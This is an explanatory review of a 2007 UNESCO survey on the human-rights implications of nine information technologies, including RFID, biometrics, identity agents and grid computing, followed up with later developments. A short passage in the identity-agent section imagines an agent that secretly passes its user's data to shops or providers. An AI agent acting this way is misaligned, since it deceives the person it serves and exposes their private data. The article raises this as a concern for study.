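# "Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies: A Survey" (UNESCO Information for All Programme, 2007)

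## What was the survey, and how did it judge a technology?

*Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies: A Survey*, by Mary Rundle and Chris Conley (2007), is a 92-page report on nine information technologies and their likely effect on human rights and access to information. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published it in March 2007. The technologies ranged from quantum computing to a scheme for labelling web pages so that programs could interpret them. Rundle and Conley read about each technology and interviewed or wrote to people who were building or studying it, rather than using a questionnaire. They then assessed what they had learned against a list of goals that UNESCO had already set itself.

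UNESCO asked for the survey. In a foreword, Abdul Waheed Khan, then its Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, explained that new technologies arrive before lawmakers have absorbed the previous ones, so lawmakers make choices with serious moral consequences in a hurry. He asked whether governments should let the market oblige people to take part in digital systems or subsidise more traditional ways of living, and whether they should let technology develop as it will or try to program machines to safeguard human rights. Khan hoped the report would alert UNESCO's member states to such choices. In its announcement, *UNESCO Survey on Infoethics Released* (2007), UNESCO described the survey as having a short chapter in lay terms on each technology.

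A disclaimer at the front states that the ideas, facts and opinions are the authors' own and do not commit UNESCO. This is an odd arrangement, because Rundle and Conley judge each technology against UNESCO's goals. They take those goals "as a given" and argue only about how each technology affects them, not about whether they are the right goals.

### UNESCO, IFAP and "infoethics"

By 2007 UNESCO had been discussing the ethics of digital information for about ten years. *Information for All?* (Pohle, 2016), a doctoral thesis on UNESCO's policy for the information society, describes three INFOethics conferences, held in 1997, 1998 and 2000, where experts argued over private ownership of information and public access to it. The organisers of the first struggled to attract some of the speakers they wanted, partly because people in the technology business found the word "info-ethics" obscure.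 The World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, then took up the subject. *UNESCO and INFOethics* (Pohle, 2014) notes that the Geneva plan of action made UNESCO responsible for the ethical side.

The survey's catalogue entry lists it under the Information for All Programme (IFAP), through which UNESCO's member states work together on access to information and its ethics. IFAP started on 1 January 2001 and replaced two older programmes, one for libraries, archives and information services and another for computing, aimed mainly at developing countries. Three UNESCO officials, Queau, Radoykov and Plathe (2002), wrote in *UNESCO's "Information for All Programme"* that IFAP was meant to foster debate on the political, ethical and social challenges of a "global knowledge society" and to run projects for fairer access to information.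 Boyan Radoykov later edited the survey. IFAP is still running, and Digital Watch (2026) reported on its twenty-fifth anniversary year in *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion*.

Rundle and Conley use "infoethics" loosely, to mean the ethical and social consequences of advances in information and communication technology, without implying a theory of right and wrong. They judge those consequences by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the list of rights that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Pohle found that UNESCO's own ethics programmes in the 1990s likewise avoided defining ethics and relied on texts that governments had already agreed on. This approach has a practical advantage, because states that would never agree on the foundations of morality can at least refer to the same list.

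### The authors and their sources

Rundle held fellowships at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center for Internet and Society and, as a non-resident, at a similar centre at Stanford. Conley had a master's degree in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was studying law at Harvard. They produced the survey under the name Geneva Net Dialogue, a Geneva-based association that tried to bring technologists, policymakers and civil society closer together to support human rights online. Rundle directed Net Dialogue, according to the Berkman Center's *Study Looks at Ethics in Emerging Technologies*.

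The acknowledgements list 40 people, many from American universities and technology firms. The Berkman Center counted at least six of them among its "friends and affiliates", including the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain. The text cites interviews or e-mail exchanges with only seven of the 40, and the dated ones took place between August 2005 and February 2006. It shows little of what the other 33 contributed beyond two short essays printed in boxes and a reprinted blog post.

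The forty people interviewed were well placed to describe what they were building, what the next version was supposed to do, and which flaws worried them in private. Few sources would have been better for a report on technologies that had barely reached the market. But readers can't tell from the interviews how common any opinion was, even among engineers, because Rundle and Conley don't count answers or explain how they chose the people or the nine technologies. The interviews also can't show how things looked from the poorer countries whose access to information is one of the report's main concerns. Of the seven people with a credited conversation, only Ronaldo Lemos of Creative Commons Brazil was writing from a developing country. Some of the seven also had a stake in the outcome. Kim Cameron was Microsoft's chief architect for identity systems and Paul Trevithick led Higgins, an open-source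 project in the same field, so the chapter on managing identity online draws on people who had their own identity software to launch.

The survey's sources are just as mixed. The footnotes cite engineering papers, a RAND Corporation study of six companies, court rulings and newspapers, but also many Wikipedia entries, press releases and company websites. The chapter on new kinds of computer cites only Wikipedia and *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book predicting explosive growth in machine intelligence. These two sources are weak support for the chapter's statement that at least one of the new technologies is "all but certain" to keep computing power growing, though they were perhaps enough for a lay introduction.

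### Four goals

Rundle and Conley measure every technology against four infoethics goals:

1. applying human rights and fundamental freedoms in cyberspace;
2. extending the public domain of information;
3. enabling diversity of content on information networks;
4. promoting access to information and to the means of communication.

The survey gives human rights priority and derives its other three criteria from them, on the premise that everyone should share in the benefits of the technology.

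UNESCO adopted a definition of the public domain in 2003 as information that anyone may use without infringing a legal right or breaching a confidence. This includes works whose copyright has expired and data that governments choose to release. "Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies" adds examples of what should be open to all: government documents, scientific and historical data, warnings about health hazards, information on the state of technology, and the creative works of a shared culture. It also lists information about the personal data that organisations keep, so that people can judge how private their actions are, though this reads more like a privacy rule. The survey leaves open exactly where the line between public and private material should run, and puts more weight on making sure that people can find whatever is clearly public.

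Diversity of content means that networks should carry what different parts of a population want and anyone should be able to publish as well as consume. The survey's example is Brazil, where 45% of people had access to a mobile phone but only 12% had access to the internet. Phone companies there had begun to sell music, video and games, so a handful of firms could decide what much of the country saw.

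Access means both getting hold of content and being able to use it. A web page is no help to someone without a connection, and little help to someone who cannot read its language, or who is blind and has no software to read it aloud. Under this goal the survey also discusses network neutrality, the principle that a network should carry all traffic alike, regardless of content. The survey favours neutrality, but with reservations, since a neutral network also delivers spam and viruses. It raises the possibility that people's own devices might filter out harmful content better than the network could.

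The goal covers only "legal" content. Taken alone, a government could meet it by outlawing the opposition press and giving every citizen excellent access to everything else. The first goal rules this out because it includes the right to free expression, so the ranking of the goals matters.

### Eleven articles turned into questions

The survey gives the first goal by far the most space. Rundle and Conley select 11 of the Universal Declaration's 30 articles. These cover equal entitlement to rights; life, liberty and security; equality before the law; fair trial; privacy; belief; expression; assembly; political participation; education; and cultural life. They usually quote the article, consider how information technology could help people exercise the right and then how it could get in the way, and often end with a question. This approach rests on their claim that technology is in itself neutral,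 so the same device can both help and hinder a right.

Article 3 gives everyone the right to life, liberty and security of person. "Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies" reads it broadly, as covering necessities such as food and shelter, and draws from it a possible right to technology and a right to refuse it. If emergency alerts and medical information save lives, people may have a right to them whether or not they can pay. A person might also refuse to have a device implanted in their body. If shops, employers and public offices all came to expect the implant, life without it would become very hard, even though no law required it. The example is a good one because it shows how people could lose a right without anyone formally taking it away. The survey does not say whether the law should then guarantee food and shelter to the person who refused.

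The difficulty with Article 11, the presumption of innocence, is that a court must decide which to believe when a machine's record contradicts what the accused says. Rundle and Conley observe that people tend to trust the machine because such machines are usually right, although code can contain mistakes and someone may have tampered with it. They leave implicit that even a very accurate system can implicate many innocent people. Suppose a face-matching system errs once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police run it against a million innocent people, it will pick out about a hundred of them. The accused may be one of the hundred, and the system's general accuracy does little to settle whether that is so. The defendant also can't cross-examine the system like a witness, and may have no means of inspecting it.

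The survey's discussion of Article 12, which protects privacy, focuses on anonymity. People will say things anonymously that they would otherwise keep to themselves, which connects privacy to free expression in Article 19 and free association in Article 20. In a boxed essay, the law professor Wendy Seltzer notes that Voltaire and George Eliot wrote under pseudonyms, and argues that the right extends to reading and listening unobserved. But Article 12 also protects a person's "honor and reputation", and someone slandered by an anonymous writer may have nobody to sue. This conflict is within a single article, so deciding which right is more important will not resolve it. Article 12 forbids "arbitrary interference" with privacy, which raises the question of whether surveillance is arbitrary if it applies to everyone and has plausible reasons behind it, and whether it is interference if the person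 watched never notices. Much of the survey's later argument about tracking depends on these two words, but the survey defines neither.

The survey's method is good at finding places where a technology and a right may conflict, including some that an engineer or a lawyer working alone might have missed, but it offers no way to decide which side should take priority.

### The nine case studies

The case studies fill more than half of the report. They cover the semantic web (a labelling scheme for web content), digital identity management, biometrics, radio tags, sensors, location services, mesh networks that devices form among themselves, grid computing, and new kinds of computer. Most have three parts: what the technology is, how it works, and a discussion headed "Ramifications and Concerns", which refers back to the goals and articles. The order follows a short story that Rundle and Conley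 tell at the start and return to near the end, before their recommendations. In the story, computers can first interpret web pages, then people, objects and places, until networks cover the globe and there is enough pooled computing power to process everything they collect.

The case studies end with a two-page table that lists each technology's possible positive effects in one column and possible negative effects in the next. The same capability often appears in both. Location services, for instance, could help people exercise their right to associate, but could also help others block an assembly. Nearly every entry contains the word "could", and none includes an estimate of how likely or serious the effect would be.

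The table's columns are rather repetitive. The table lists the right to life, liberty and security (Article 3) among the benefits of six of the nine technologies, in several cases only on the grounds that greater efficiency raises the standard of living, a link the survey attributes to "some people". By that reasoning, almost any useful invention serves Article 3. The table names privacy among the harms of seven technologies.

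## What did it say about technologies that identify, track and connect people?

Privacy comes up often in the table of harms because most of the nine technologies create or carry records about particular people. In the case studies, biometrics, radio tags, sensors and location services create the records. Mesh networks would then carry the data, and grid computing would supply the computing power to process it.

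### Biometrics

A biometric is a physical or behavioural measurement that differs from person to person. Rundle and Conley list ten, including fingerprints, iris patterns, gait, scent and typing rhythm. A device captures the feature, an algorithm turns it into numbers, and the system stores the result in a database. The person is then "enrolled", whether or not they know it. To recognise them later, the system takes a new measurement and looks for a match among the stored ones.

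Biometric checks are of two kinds. A border gate can compare a traveller's face with the one photograph stored in their passport, to see whether the passport is theirs. A camera can also compare a face with everyone in a database, to find out who the person is. Only the database search needs a central store of faces, and it has many more chances to produce a false match. The survey doesn't distinguish between them, although its main concern about biometrics depends on a central store.

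The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, started work in 1997 on a common design for passports and other travel documents containing biometric data, and its members adopted the design in 2003. Rundle and Conley thought all 188 member states were arguably obliged to follow it, because the agency's founding treaty requires them to prevent unnecessary delays to passengers. They expected faster passport checks and more accountability, but they also thought that a proof of identity accepted by every government would be very attractive for use online. Ensuring that each person had only one such identity would require a central administrator, perhaps an international agency. International agencies have weak safeguards against abuse of power, and a single store of identities would be a prime target for attackers. Anyone with access could connect a person's travel,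 spending, contacts and reading, which could mean "the effective end of anonymity".

Well over a hundred countries now issue the kind of passport the survey described, with a chip that holds a digital photograph, but they have no central administrator. Each country issues its own passports and keeps its own records. ICAO runs a directory of the digital certificates that border officers use to check that a chip is genuine, but the directory contains no data about travellers. The survey concedes in a footnote that companies can build profiles without any global identifier. This weakens its argument a good deal, since a phone number and a payment card already link many of a person's records.

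### Radio tags

Radio frequency identification (RFID) uses a small tag with a chip and an antenna. When a nearby reader sends a radio signal, the tag returns an identifying number and sometimes other data, such as a price or a factory of origin. The reader doesn't need a line of sight to the tag, so it can count a whole pallet of goods as a lorry is loaded.

How easily someone can track a tag depends on its power supply. A passive tag has no battery and runs on the small current that the reader's signal induces in its antenna, so it transmits only when a reader is within a few metres. In 2006 passive tags cost about seven US cents each in bulk, and the smallest were 0.15 millimetres square without the antenna. A semi-passive tag has a battery but still transmits only in response to a reader. An active tag uses its battery to broadcast by itself over tens of metres. Active tags cost a few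 dollars each.

The benefits the survey describes are mostly savings and convenience. Airlines hoped to save $700 million a year on baggage handling, and one company made talking labels that told blind patients what was in a medicine packet. The main worry is that a shop can link the tags on someone's purchases to the name on their credit card. Katherine Albrecht, who directed a consumer privacy group, warned that tags could keep giving out data after the sale and become beacons for trackers. "Beacon" is a little strong for a passive tag, because a tracker would have to put readers where people walk, but readers in doorways would be enough, and the person would have no way of noticing.

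Rundle and Conley quote an expert's 2004 forecast that by 2010 more than 500 billion tags would enter circulation every year. That would have been over 70 per person. The forecast was far too high. In 2018, manufacturers sold 15.4 billion chips for the ultra-high-frequency tags common on retail goods, according to I-Connect007's *RAIN RFID Technology Growing Fast Across Many Markets* (2019). The trade body for these tags, the RAIN Alliance (2025), counted a record 52.8 billion in 2024. In March 2026 it reported 42.7 billion for 2025, which ABI Research described as the first major decrease. Some of the drop may be because only four manufacturers supplied figures for 2025, compared with five for 2024.

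A broader forecast, reprinted in RFID Roundup's *RFID Market Set to Reach US$23 Billion by 2036* (2025), put 2025 sales of all passive tags at around 55 billion, about a ninth of what the expert had expected 15 years earlier. In *2025 RAIN RFID Market Report*, even Krebs (2025), who expects rapid growth, projects just over 115 billion ultra-high-frequency chips a year by 2029.

The survey's own judgement that RFID had "an almost guaranteed place" in the near future was much safer. Albrecht's worry may also have become more realistic. Reading an ultra-high-frequency tag has so far required dedicated equipment, but the RAIN Alliance reports that chip suppliers are building readers into smartphones and that some business handsets already have them. It also expects tags to carry the product information that the European Union will require on many goods, so that a recycling plant, for example,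 could read it at the end of a product's life. Those tags would have to keep working after the sale, and phones with readers would let many more people read them.

### Skimmed cards and implants

Some of the dangers already existed in 2006. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts and RSA Labs showed that a small homemade reader could take cardholders' details from RFID credit cards through a wallet or clothing. Card issuers said most cards had strong encryption, but none of the recently issued cards the researchers examined was secure. That July, two hackers copied the identity of a VeriChip, a tag the size of a grain of rice that its manufacturer sold for implanting in people. A copied implant is harder to replace than a copied card because replacing it takes a medical procedure.

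Implants were already in use. A nightclub with branches in Barcelona and Rotterdam offered them to favoured customers as a way to pay for drinks. The Mexican attorney general's office gave staff implants in 2004, to control access to secure areas and to help find them if they were kidnapped. If these implants were passive tags, they would have been little help in finding a victim, because a searcher would have had to get within a few metres to detect the tag.

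The survey also asks who would be responsible if people came to need a tag for ordinary commerce, though no law required one. A person who objected could hardly accuse the state of imposing the tag, so they would have to argue that the government had given up its duty to protect their autonomy by letting the market impose it. Wisconsin avoided the problem in 2006 by making it illegal to require anyone to have an implant, and other American states followed.

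### Badges in hospitals and offices

The survey's two most useful examples of tracking both involve badges. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, two Singapore hospitals gave active RFID tags to staff, patients and visitors. As RFID Journal's *Singapore Fights SARS with RFID* (2003) explains, receivers in the ceiling recorded when each person entered or left a zone. If a patient later turned out to have SARS, staff could look up everyone who had been near them. The disease had an incubation period of 10 days, and the system deleted visitors' records after 21 days.

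The engineers had to adjust the receivers to remove blind spots and overlaps, but the system then followed more than 500 people a day. Neither hospital found a real case during the trials, so the system had not yet traced one when the report appeared. The trials were therefore good evidence that the tracking worked, but not that it slowed an epidemic.

Rundle and Conley imagined a government extending this in a pandemic, with tags in identity cards and readers at building entrances. When Covid-19 came, Singapore's national contact-tracing tool, TraceTogether, used Bluetooth instead, but Sengkang General Hospital did use RFID. In The Straits Times' *Sengkang General Hospital taps tech for contact tracing even before Covid-19 arrival*, the hospital reported that RFID and Wi-Fi together let it trace contacts in 10 to 20 minutes, compared with a few hours to a day by hand.

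Office badges were less carefully managed. For *9 to 5* (2005), Edward Balkovich, Tora Bikson and Gordon Bitko of RAND, an American research institute, interviewed the people who ran badge systems at six organisations, each with at least 1,500 employees. The badges opened doors, and the systems recorded who had used which door and when. Five of the six also used these records for other purposes, mainly to investigate theft or misconduct. After taking over another firm, one checked whether staff were keeping to company working hours. Another had linked its badges to medical records, so that first responders could scan an unconscious employee's badge and learn about allergies. None of the five had told its staff about the further uses, and all six kept the records indefinitely.

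The survey slightly overstates these results. It calls all six organisations companies, though two were nonprofits, and it uses them as evidence of what "U.S. companies" do. The RAND researchers said that six cases could not support a generalisation. They also raised a problem that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Privacy codes usually give people a right to inspect and correct records about themselves, but an employee accused of entering a storeroom eight months ago is unlikely to remember where they were that afternoon, so the right to correct the record is of little use to them.

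Deleting records sooner would help more. RAND recommended keeping them only as long as needed for their permitted uses and any appeals. The Singapore hospitals in effect did this by basing their 21-day retention period on the incubation period. The survey describes both cases but doesn't draw this rule from them.

### Sensors and location services

A sensor reacts to something in its surroundings, such as heat or a chemical, and turns the reaction into a measurement. With a small processor, a radio and a battery, it can send measurements from a distance for years. The survey's best example of a benefit is a disposable chip, then under development, that would diagnose bird flu from a tiny blood sample in an hour rather than the several days laboratories took.

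Unlike badges, sensors can collect information about people who carry no device and have not consented. A device that maps the heat of a forest fire could also show what someone is doing on the other side of a wall. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant before using it in this way. Rundle and Conley mistakenly describe the ruling as a ban on such use by the police, but they are right that it did not restrict anyone else.

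The survey also raises concerns about how data collected for a good reason could be used later. Health officials might use sensors to find an infectious disease and then draw a quarantine zone that discriminates against part of the population. Consent when the data is collected wouldn't prevent this, because nobody might have thought of the later use yet. It is also unclear whether readings from a company's sensors in a public street would belong to the company or to everybody. David Clark, one of the internet's leading architects, asked whether there would be "an open infrastructure for sensors", a question the survey does not answer.

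Location services work out where a person is and then use or share that location. A phone network can estimate a phone's position from its distance to several masts, and satellite positioning works where masts are sparse. Nearby Wi-Fi points can show where in a building someone is. This information can help an ambulance reach a crashed car or help friends meet, but it can also help the police or a hostile crowd break up a gathering. People may stay at home just because they think someone is watching them.

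Rundle and Conley ask who should know a person's whereabouts. A map provider has to know where its user is to give directions, but this doesn't entitle it to keep or share the information. They suggest that software could ask people when, and to whom, they want to reveal their location. Phones now do something similar when an app first requests a location. The survey also recognized that this idea is limited, because cameras with face recognition can identify people without their permission. *Dilemmas of Privacy and Surveillance*, a 2007 report from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, predicted that searchable camera footage would one day let people "Google spacetime" to find out where someone had been at a given moment.

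### Mesh networks

In a mesh network, phones or computers detect one another and pass messages from device to device, with no central hub. If one device fails, messages can take another route. Rescuers at a chemical spill could set up a mesh network on the spot. A village could use one to share a single internet connection and extend its reach by adding devices.

The survey claims that a dense mesh also needs less transmitting power, and mentions the inverse-square law in a footnote. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the strength. To deliver the same strength over a distance *d*, a transmitter needs power *kd*², where *k* depends on the equipment.

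- One hop of 100 metres needs *k* × 100² = 10,000*k*.
- Four hops of 25 metres need 4 × *k* × 25² = 2,500*k*, a quarter as much.

This leaves out the power that devices use to receive and process a message. If each hop uses an extra amount *c*, the four short hops use 2,500*k* + 4*c* and the long one uses 10,000*k* + *c*, so relaying saves power only if *c* is less than 2,500*k*. Over short distances, relaying can easily use more power than it saves. It also sends each message over the air four times, and the survey acknowledges that large networks on a single channel become congested.

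Internet providers can filter traffic, at a government's request or for their own commercial reasons. Neighbours on a mesh network can exchange messages without a provider, which Rundle and Conley count as a gain for free expression. But anything from the wider internet still has to come through the few devices connected to it. The companies serving those devices may end up with more power over the community than before, and one broken link can cut everybody off from the wider internet. The survey sensibly recommends several links run by separate operators. It also warns that viruses can spread easily on a network with no checkpoints, which could lead people to demand the identity checks that the survey elsewhere describes as a threat to privacy.

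### Grid computing

Grid computing joins many computers so they work as one powerful machine. Each owner states what spare capacity they can offer and who may use it. Software divides a large job into pieces, sends them to different machines and puts the results back together. Other programs find free machines, check permissions and arrange payment. A person with a cheap terminal and a connection could then run a climate model.

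Rundle and Conley saw that this might not help the poor much. If companies ran the grid, many people would be unable to pay, and if they didn't, someone would have to subsidise it. Whoever controlled the login could also shut people out.

The survey's other objection is weaker. It argues that a grid "by its nature" has to distinguish between kinds of content, so it would encourage "deep packet inspection", in which network operators look inside the traffic and may block some of it. But a grid needs information about how large a job is, where its data is and who is allowed to run it, and none of this requires a network operator to read what people send. The survey's evidence is that a list of a grid's basic features left out network neutrality, and that a grid standards group was working with a telecommunications body that favoured treating traffic differently. This shows that grids and differential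 treatment of traffic had some of the same supporters, but not that grids require such treatment.

The open public grid never became the normal way to get computing power. Scientists still use grids, notably to process data from the particle physics laboratory CERN, but most other people rely on cloud computing, in which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out machines in their own data centres. The survey correctly predicted that small, cheap devices would rely on powerful computers elsewhere. The commercial version it raised concerns about became the norm, so its questions about price and control of access are more relevant today than its description of strangers sharing spare capacity.

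### Weighing the benefits against the harms

The survey counts efficiency as a benefit under Article 3, the right to life, so a supermarket's savings from counting its stock more cheaply fall under the same right as a quick test for bird flu. Article 25 of the Universal Declaration, on the standard of living, would fit efficiency better. It covers food, clothing, housing and medical care, but it isn't among the 11 articles that Rundle and Conley selected. Had they used it, they would have had to ask whether a technology helped people who lacked those things, which the supermarket's savings may or may not do.

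This makes the lack of any rule for trade-offs more serious. With life on one side of the table and privacy on the other, a reader could conclude that life must come first. The survey comes close to this conclusion in its discussion of implants for disease control, where it suggests that people's convictions may have to give way to public health. It doesn't address how dangerous the disease would have to be, or whether a removable badge would work as well.

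The Royal Academy of Engineering asked similar questions. Its report recommended research into whether surveillance cameras work well enough to justify the intrusion. It also recommended that organisations should not identify people when they only need to know that someone is entitled to a service. A bus company, for example, needs to know that a passenger has paid, but not the passenger's name. Such tests won't settle every case, but they would have distinguished the Singapore badges, which had a stated purpose and a short life, from the office records that employers kept for ever and never explained.

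Rundle and Conley set out only to "flag" concerns, and covering nine technologies in under 50 pages left little room for more. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, likewise read the survey as an outline that would be good for discussion in class. This limited aim is a fair answer to the complaint that the survey doesn't decide the hard cases, but a less convincing excuse for giving every concern much the same weight. Researchers had already skimmed credit cards through people's clothes, while a world identity agency was a guess about the distant future. A minister with time to deal with only one of these concerns would get little help from the summary table.

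## What did it foresee about machines that act for people?

Rundle and Conley expected programs to do a lot on people's behalf. In a short story near the start of the survey, a person delegates their identity to a program "so it can think and act on his behalf". The program might negotiate for a rental car, control which friends can see the person's calendar, or pay tax on an online purchase. The survey has no chapter on artificial intelligence, and the phrase occurs only once, in a footnote naming the MIT laboratory where David Clark worked.

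Three of the case studies describe what programs would need in order to act for people. The semantic web was meant to let them interpret what they found online, and digital identity management would let them act in someone's name. New kinds of computer would then make these programs far more powerful.

### Labels that programs can read

An ordinary web page includes instructions for displaying the word "Washington", but nothing that lets a program determine whether the word means a president, a city or a state. The semantic web, a project of the web's main standards body, would add labels that specify the meaning in a form programs can use. In one of the labelling languages the survey lists, each label is a statement with three parts: a thing, a property and a value. Suppose a label on one site identifies a woman as the author of a novel, and a label on another gives the year of her death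 as 1930. A program with the rule that copyright ends 70 years after an author's death can work out that the novel is now free to use, though neither site mentions copyright.

Rundle and Conley hoped that people would be able to search in this way for works in the public domain, versions in other languages, or evidence against a page's claims. They also saw that internet providers could use the labels to slow or block particular kinds of content. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they worried that people who received only what they asked for would stop coming across opposing views. They noted that others disagreed, arguing that even 15% exposure to differing views might be more than people had before.

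"Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies" concluded that the semantic web would probably do more good than harm, and that the harms could happen without it. The second point has held up well. Social media feeds now choose posts by using each person's past behaviour to predict what they will look at. This can narrow what people see without anyone labelling the posts or asking for them.

A more unusual concern in the survey is that labels could put people in the same category as objects. An airport system might list a passenger and a suitcase together as things to track. This is harmless in itself, since an airline needs to know where both are, but it would matter if the system applied the same rules to both, for example by letting the airline sell a record of the passenger's movements as freely as the suitcase's.

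### Buying something through an identity agent

The internet's designers didn't include a way to check who people were, because the early users were mostly computer scientists who trusted one another. By 2005 this had become a problem for business. The survey cites a study of 5,000 online consumers in which more than 42% of online shoppers said they were cutting back because of worries about security and privacy. Microsoft had tried to sell an identity system, but people didn't want one powerful company handling all their personal data.

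The newer designs divided the data among several "identity providers". One might hold a person's card details, another their date of birth and another their medical records. The person would deal with all of them through an identity agent, a program on their computer or phone. If they wanted to buy wine, for example, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The customer unlocks the agent, perhaps with a fingerprint, and picks an icon that looks like a card in a wallet.
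2. The shop's computer tells the agent which facts it needs, such as proof of age.
3. The agent requests those facts from the identity provider that holds them.
4. The provider sends back a sealed token, a package of data whose origin the shop can check.
5. The agent removes whatever the shop doesn't need. In the survey's example, a token giving a birth date of 20 July 1969 becomes one stating only that the person is over 21.

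The customer could approve every exchange, or approve one and let later ones happen automatically.

The last step is hard because the seal breaks if anyone changes the contents, including the agent. If the agent rewrites the token, the shop can't verify the new claim, and the agent belongs to a customer who may be 17. The provider could issue an "over 21" token itself, but if it does so on request, it learns when the customer is shopping. Cryptography can solve this. In 2000, Stefan Brands published a method for proving one fact from a signed document without revealing the rest. The survey doesn't mention the method, although Brands is one of the 40 people thanked in the survey. Such methods are still hard to adopt widely. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online, described fitting them into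 existing identity standards as a significant challenge. The survey listed OpenID in a footnote, among other young identity projects.

### Who would control the agent?

Rundle and Conley warned that nothing in the technology guaranteed that the agent would act in its user's interests. It might secretly pass data to the shop or to an identity provider. Shops and providers could also collude without the agent. By matching the provider's record of who the customer is with the shop's record of what they bought, they could rebuild the profile that the divided system was meant to prevent.

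The survey also predicted that a few providers might dominate, either because people found it inconvenient to divide up their data or because shops accepted only certain providers. This was a good forecast, as many people now sign in to other companies' websites with an account from Google, Apple or Facebook. The survey's forecast for Microsoft's new system, CardSpace, was worse. It gave the system a "strong probability of taking root" because Windows already ran on hundreds of millions of machines, but Microsoft abandoned CardSpace in 2011.

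A government or a very large company might also take over the system and give everyone a single identifier, perhaps backed by biometrics. These dangers all come from people misusing the tools. The summary table adds a different danger, that people could end up "at the mercy of machines tasked to act as agents". According to the case study, "perhaps the biggest unknown" is how machines will treat people whose data is so well organised. The study then quotes Kim Cameron, the Microsoft architect.

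In e-mails in autumn 2005, Cameron wrote that, looking 20 years ahead, the greater concern was how "network intelligence responds to who we are". Besides the abuse of power, Cameron saw "other equally chilling possible futures" involving the relationship between humanity and machine intelligence. Cameron thought that people would probably not want to discuss this, but that the two dangers could reinforce each other.

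This is striking from someone who was building one of these systems and had every commercial reason to be reassuring. But Cameron doesn't explain how the dangers would reinforce each other, and the survey moves straight on to biometrics. One possibility is that a machine that can search well-organised records would let a much smaller group hunt for dissenters. A government once needed thousands of clerks and informers for that work, and some of them would leak or refuse.

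### The virtual "brain"

The survey's most ambitious prediction is that worldwide networks, pooled computers and new kinds of chip could together form "a large virtual 'brain'". Rundle and Conley drew on the hardware chapter of a book by Ray Kurzweil for their account of the chips. Kurzweil argued more broadly that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and later far surpass it. The survey doesn't discuss that argument or explain how more computing power would produce anything like thought.

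The survey describes chips built in three dimensions from carbon nanotubes, computers made of single molecules or living cells, and computers that use light or quantum effects. Most of the growth in computing power since then has come from silicon instead. The survey also says that some new machines would be good at repeating one calculation across a large set of data, as in image processing. That description fits the silicon graphics chips on which companies now train AI.

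The survey makes the same remark about quantum computers, where it is wrong. It describes a quantum computer as representing every possible state and eventually producing the one that corresponds to the solution. A set of *n* quantum bits does have 2ⁿ possible readings, each with a number *a* called its amplitude. But measuring the bits gives only one reading, with probability |*a*|². A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. The best-known is factoring a large number, where the input is a single number, not a large data set. The summary table's warning that new computers could enable decryption is more accurate, because some widely used codes are secure only as long as factoring is hard.

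### Ranking people above things

The survey's remedy is to program machines to put data about people "on a higher plane" than data about things. A program would treat personal data as private, but not weather data. It would handle data about a fingerprint or a person's walk with more care than data about mud, a car engine or a running dog. Rundle and Conley thought that if people made the right choices early on, future computers might even "guard human rights better than people have to date".

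To do this, someone would first have to define what counts as data about people. The number on a shampoo bottle's radio tag becomes data about a customer once a shop links it to a credit card, though the number itself hasn't changed. So the right label for a piece of data depends on what else its holder knows.

Someone would also have to write rules for handling the labelled data, and every machine that received a copy would have to follow them. A company that profits from the data has a reason to ignore them. Web browsers later included something similar, a "Do Not Track" signal for users who did not want websites to track them, and most sites ignored it. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically much like it but has had more effect in California, mostly because the law there requires many businesses to honour it.

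Ranking would be the wrong kind of rule even if every machine obeyed it. Data about an approaching storm can matter far more to people's lives than a list of someone's favourite songs. Valuing data highly also doesn't mean protecting it. A secret police force values personal data above mud too, and the labels would help it find what it wanted. A right limits what others may do to a person. A label can state such a limit, for example that only a patient's doctor may read a record, but someone still has to enforce it.

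Near its end, the survey briefly suggests a better idea, that identity systems could assert a person's rights and seek automatic redress if someone violated them. This would at least attach a consequence to the label, though Rundle and Conley don't explain who would provide the redress. Companies can already use a narrower version. South describes filters that mask personal details in a customer database before an AI model summarises it. This is workable because one company controls both the data and the filter, and can decide in advance what to hide.

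### Is technology neutral?

The proposal to build respect for rights into machines is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that "technology in itself is neutral". Rundle and Conley repeat versions of this claim for radio tags, sensors and grids. Yet in a footnote two pages before they first state it, they leave open whether technology is neutral. They write that someone has to decide whether a labelling scheme puts humans in the same category as objects, and that values may enter the technology at that point.

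Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues drew on the survey for their assessment method in *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies*. They found its attention to both good and bad effects compelling, and mostly shared its view of technologies as tools whose uses people can judge by existing moral standards. But they rejected the idea that technology is neutral, quoting the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law that technology is "neither good, nor bad; nor is it neutral". They argued that developing or using technology is "never a value-free act" because there is always some disruption. This seems a weak reason, since something can be disruptive without expressing anyone's values, as when a flood disrupts a town.

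A broad kind of technology, such as radio tags, can serve good or bad ends, so it makes little sense to approve or condemn all of it. Rundle and Conley could reply that they meant only this, and Kranzberg could have agreed. But a particular design can favour one outcome over another. Suppose one identity agent sends the wine shop only confirmation that a customer is over 21, and another sends the full date of birth. The customer, the shop and the purchase are the same, and nobody has misused anything, but the second agent gives away more because its designers chose to build it that way. If designs couldn't differ like this, there would be no point in the survey's proposal to code respect for rights into machines.

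### The agents of 2026

Cameron's 20 years ended in 2025, and companies now sell programs that act for people. OpenAI's Dots are AI assistants that can browse the web, send e-mail and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Forlini reported in December that OpenAI had opened them to more subscribers (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival assistant can both access a user's e-mail, logins and calendar, according to Parvez (*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). The survey's story about rental cars and shared calendars described well what people would want from such a program.

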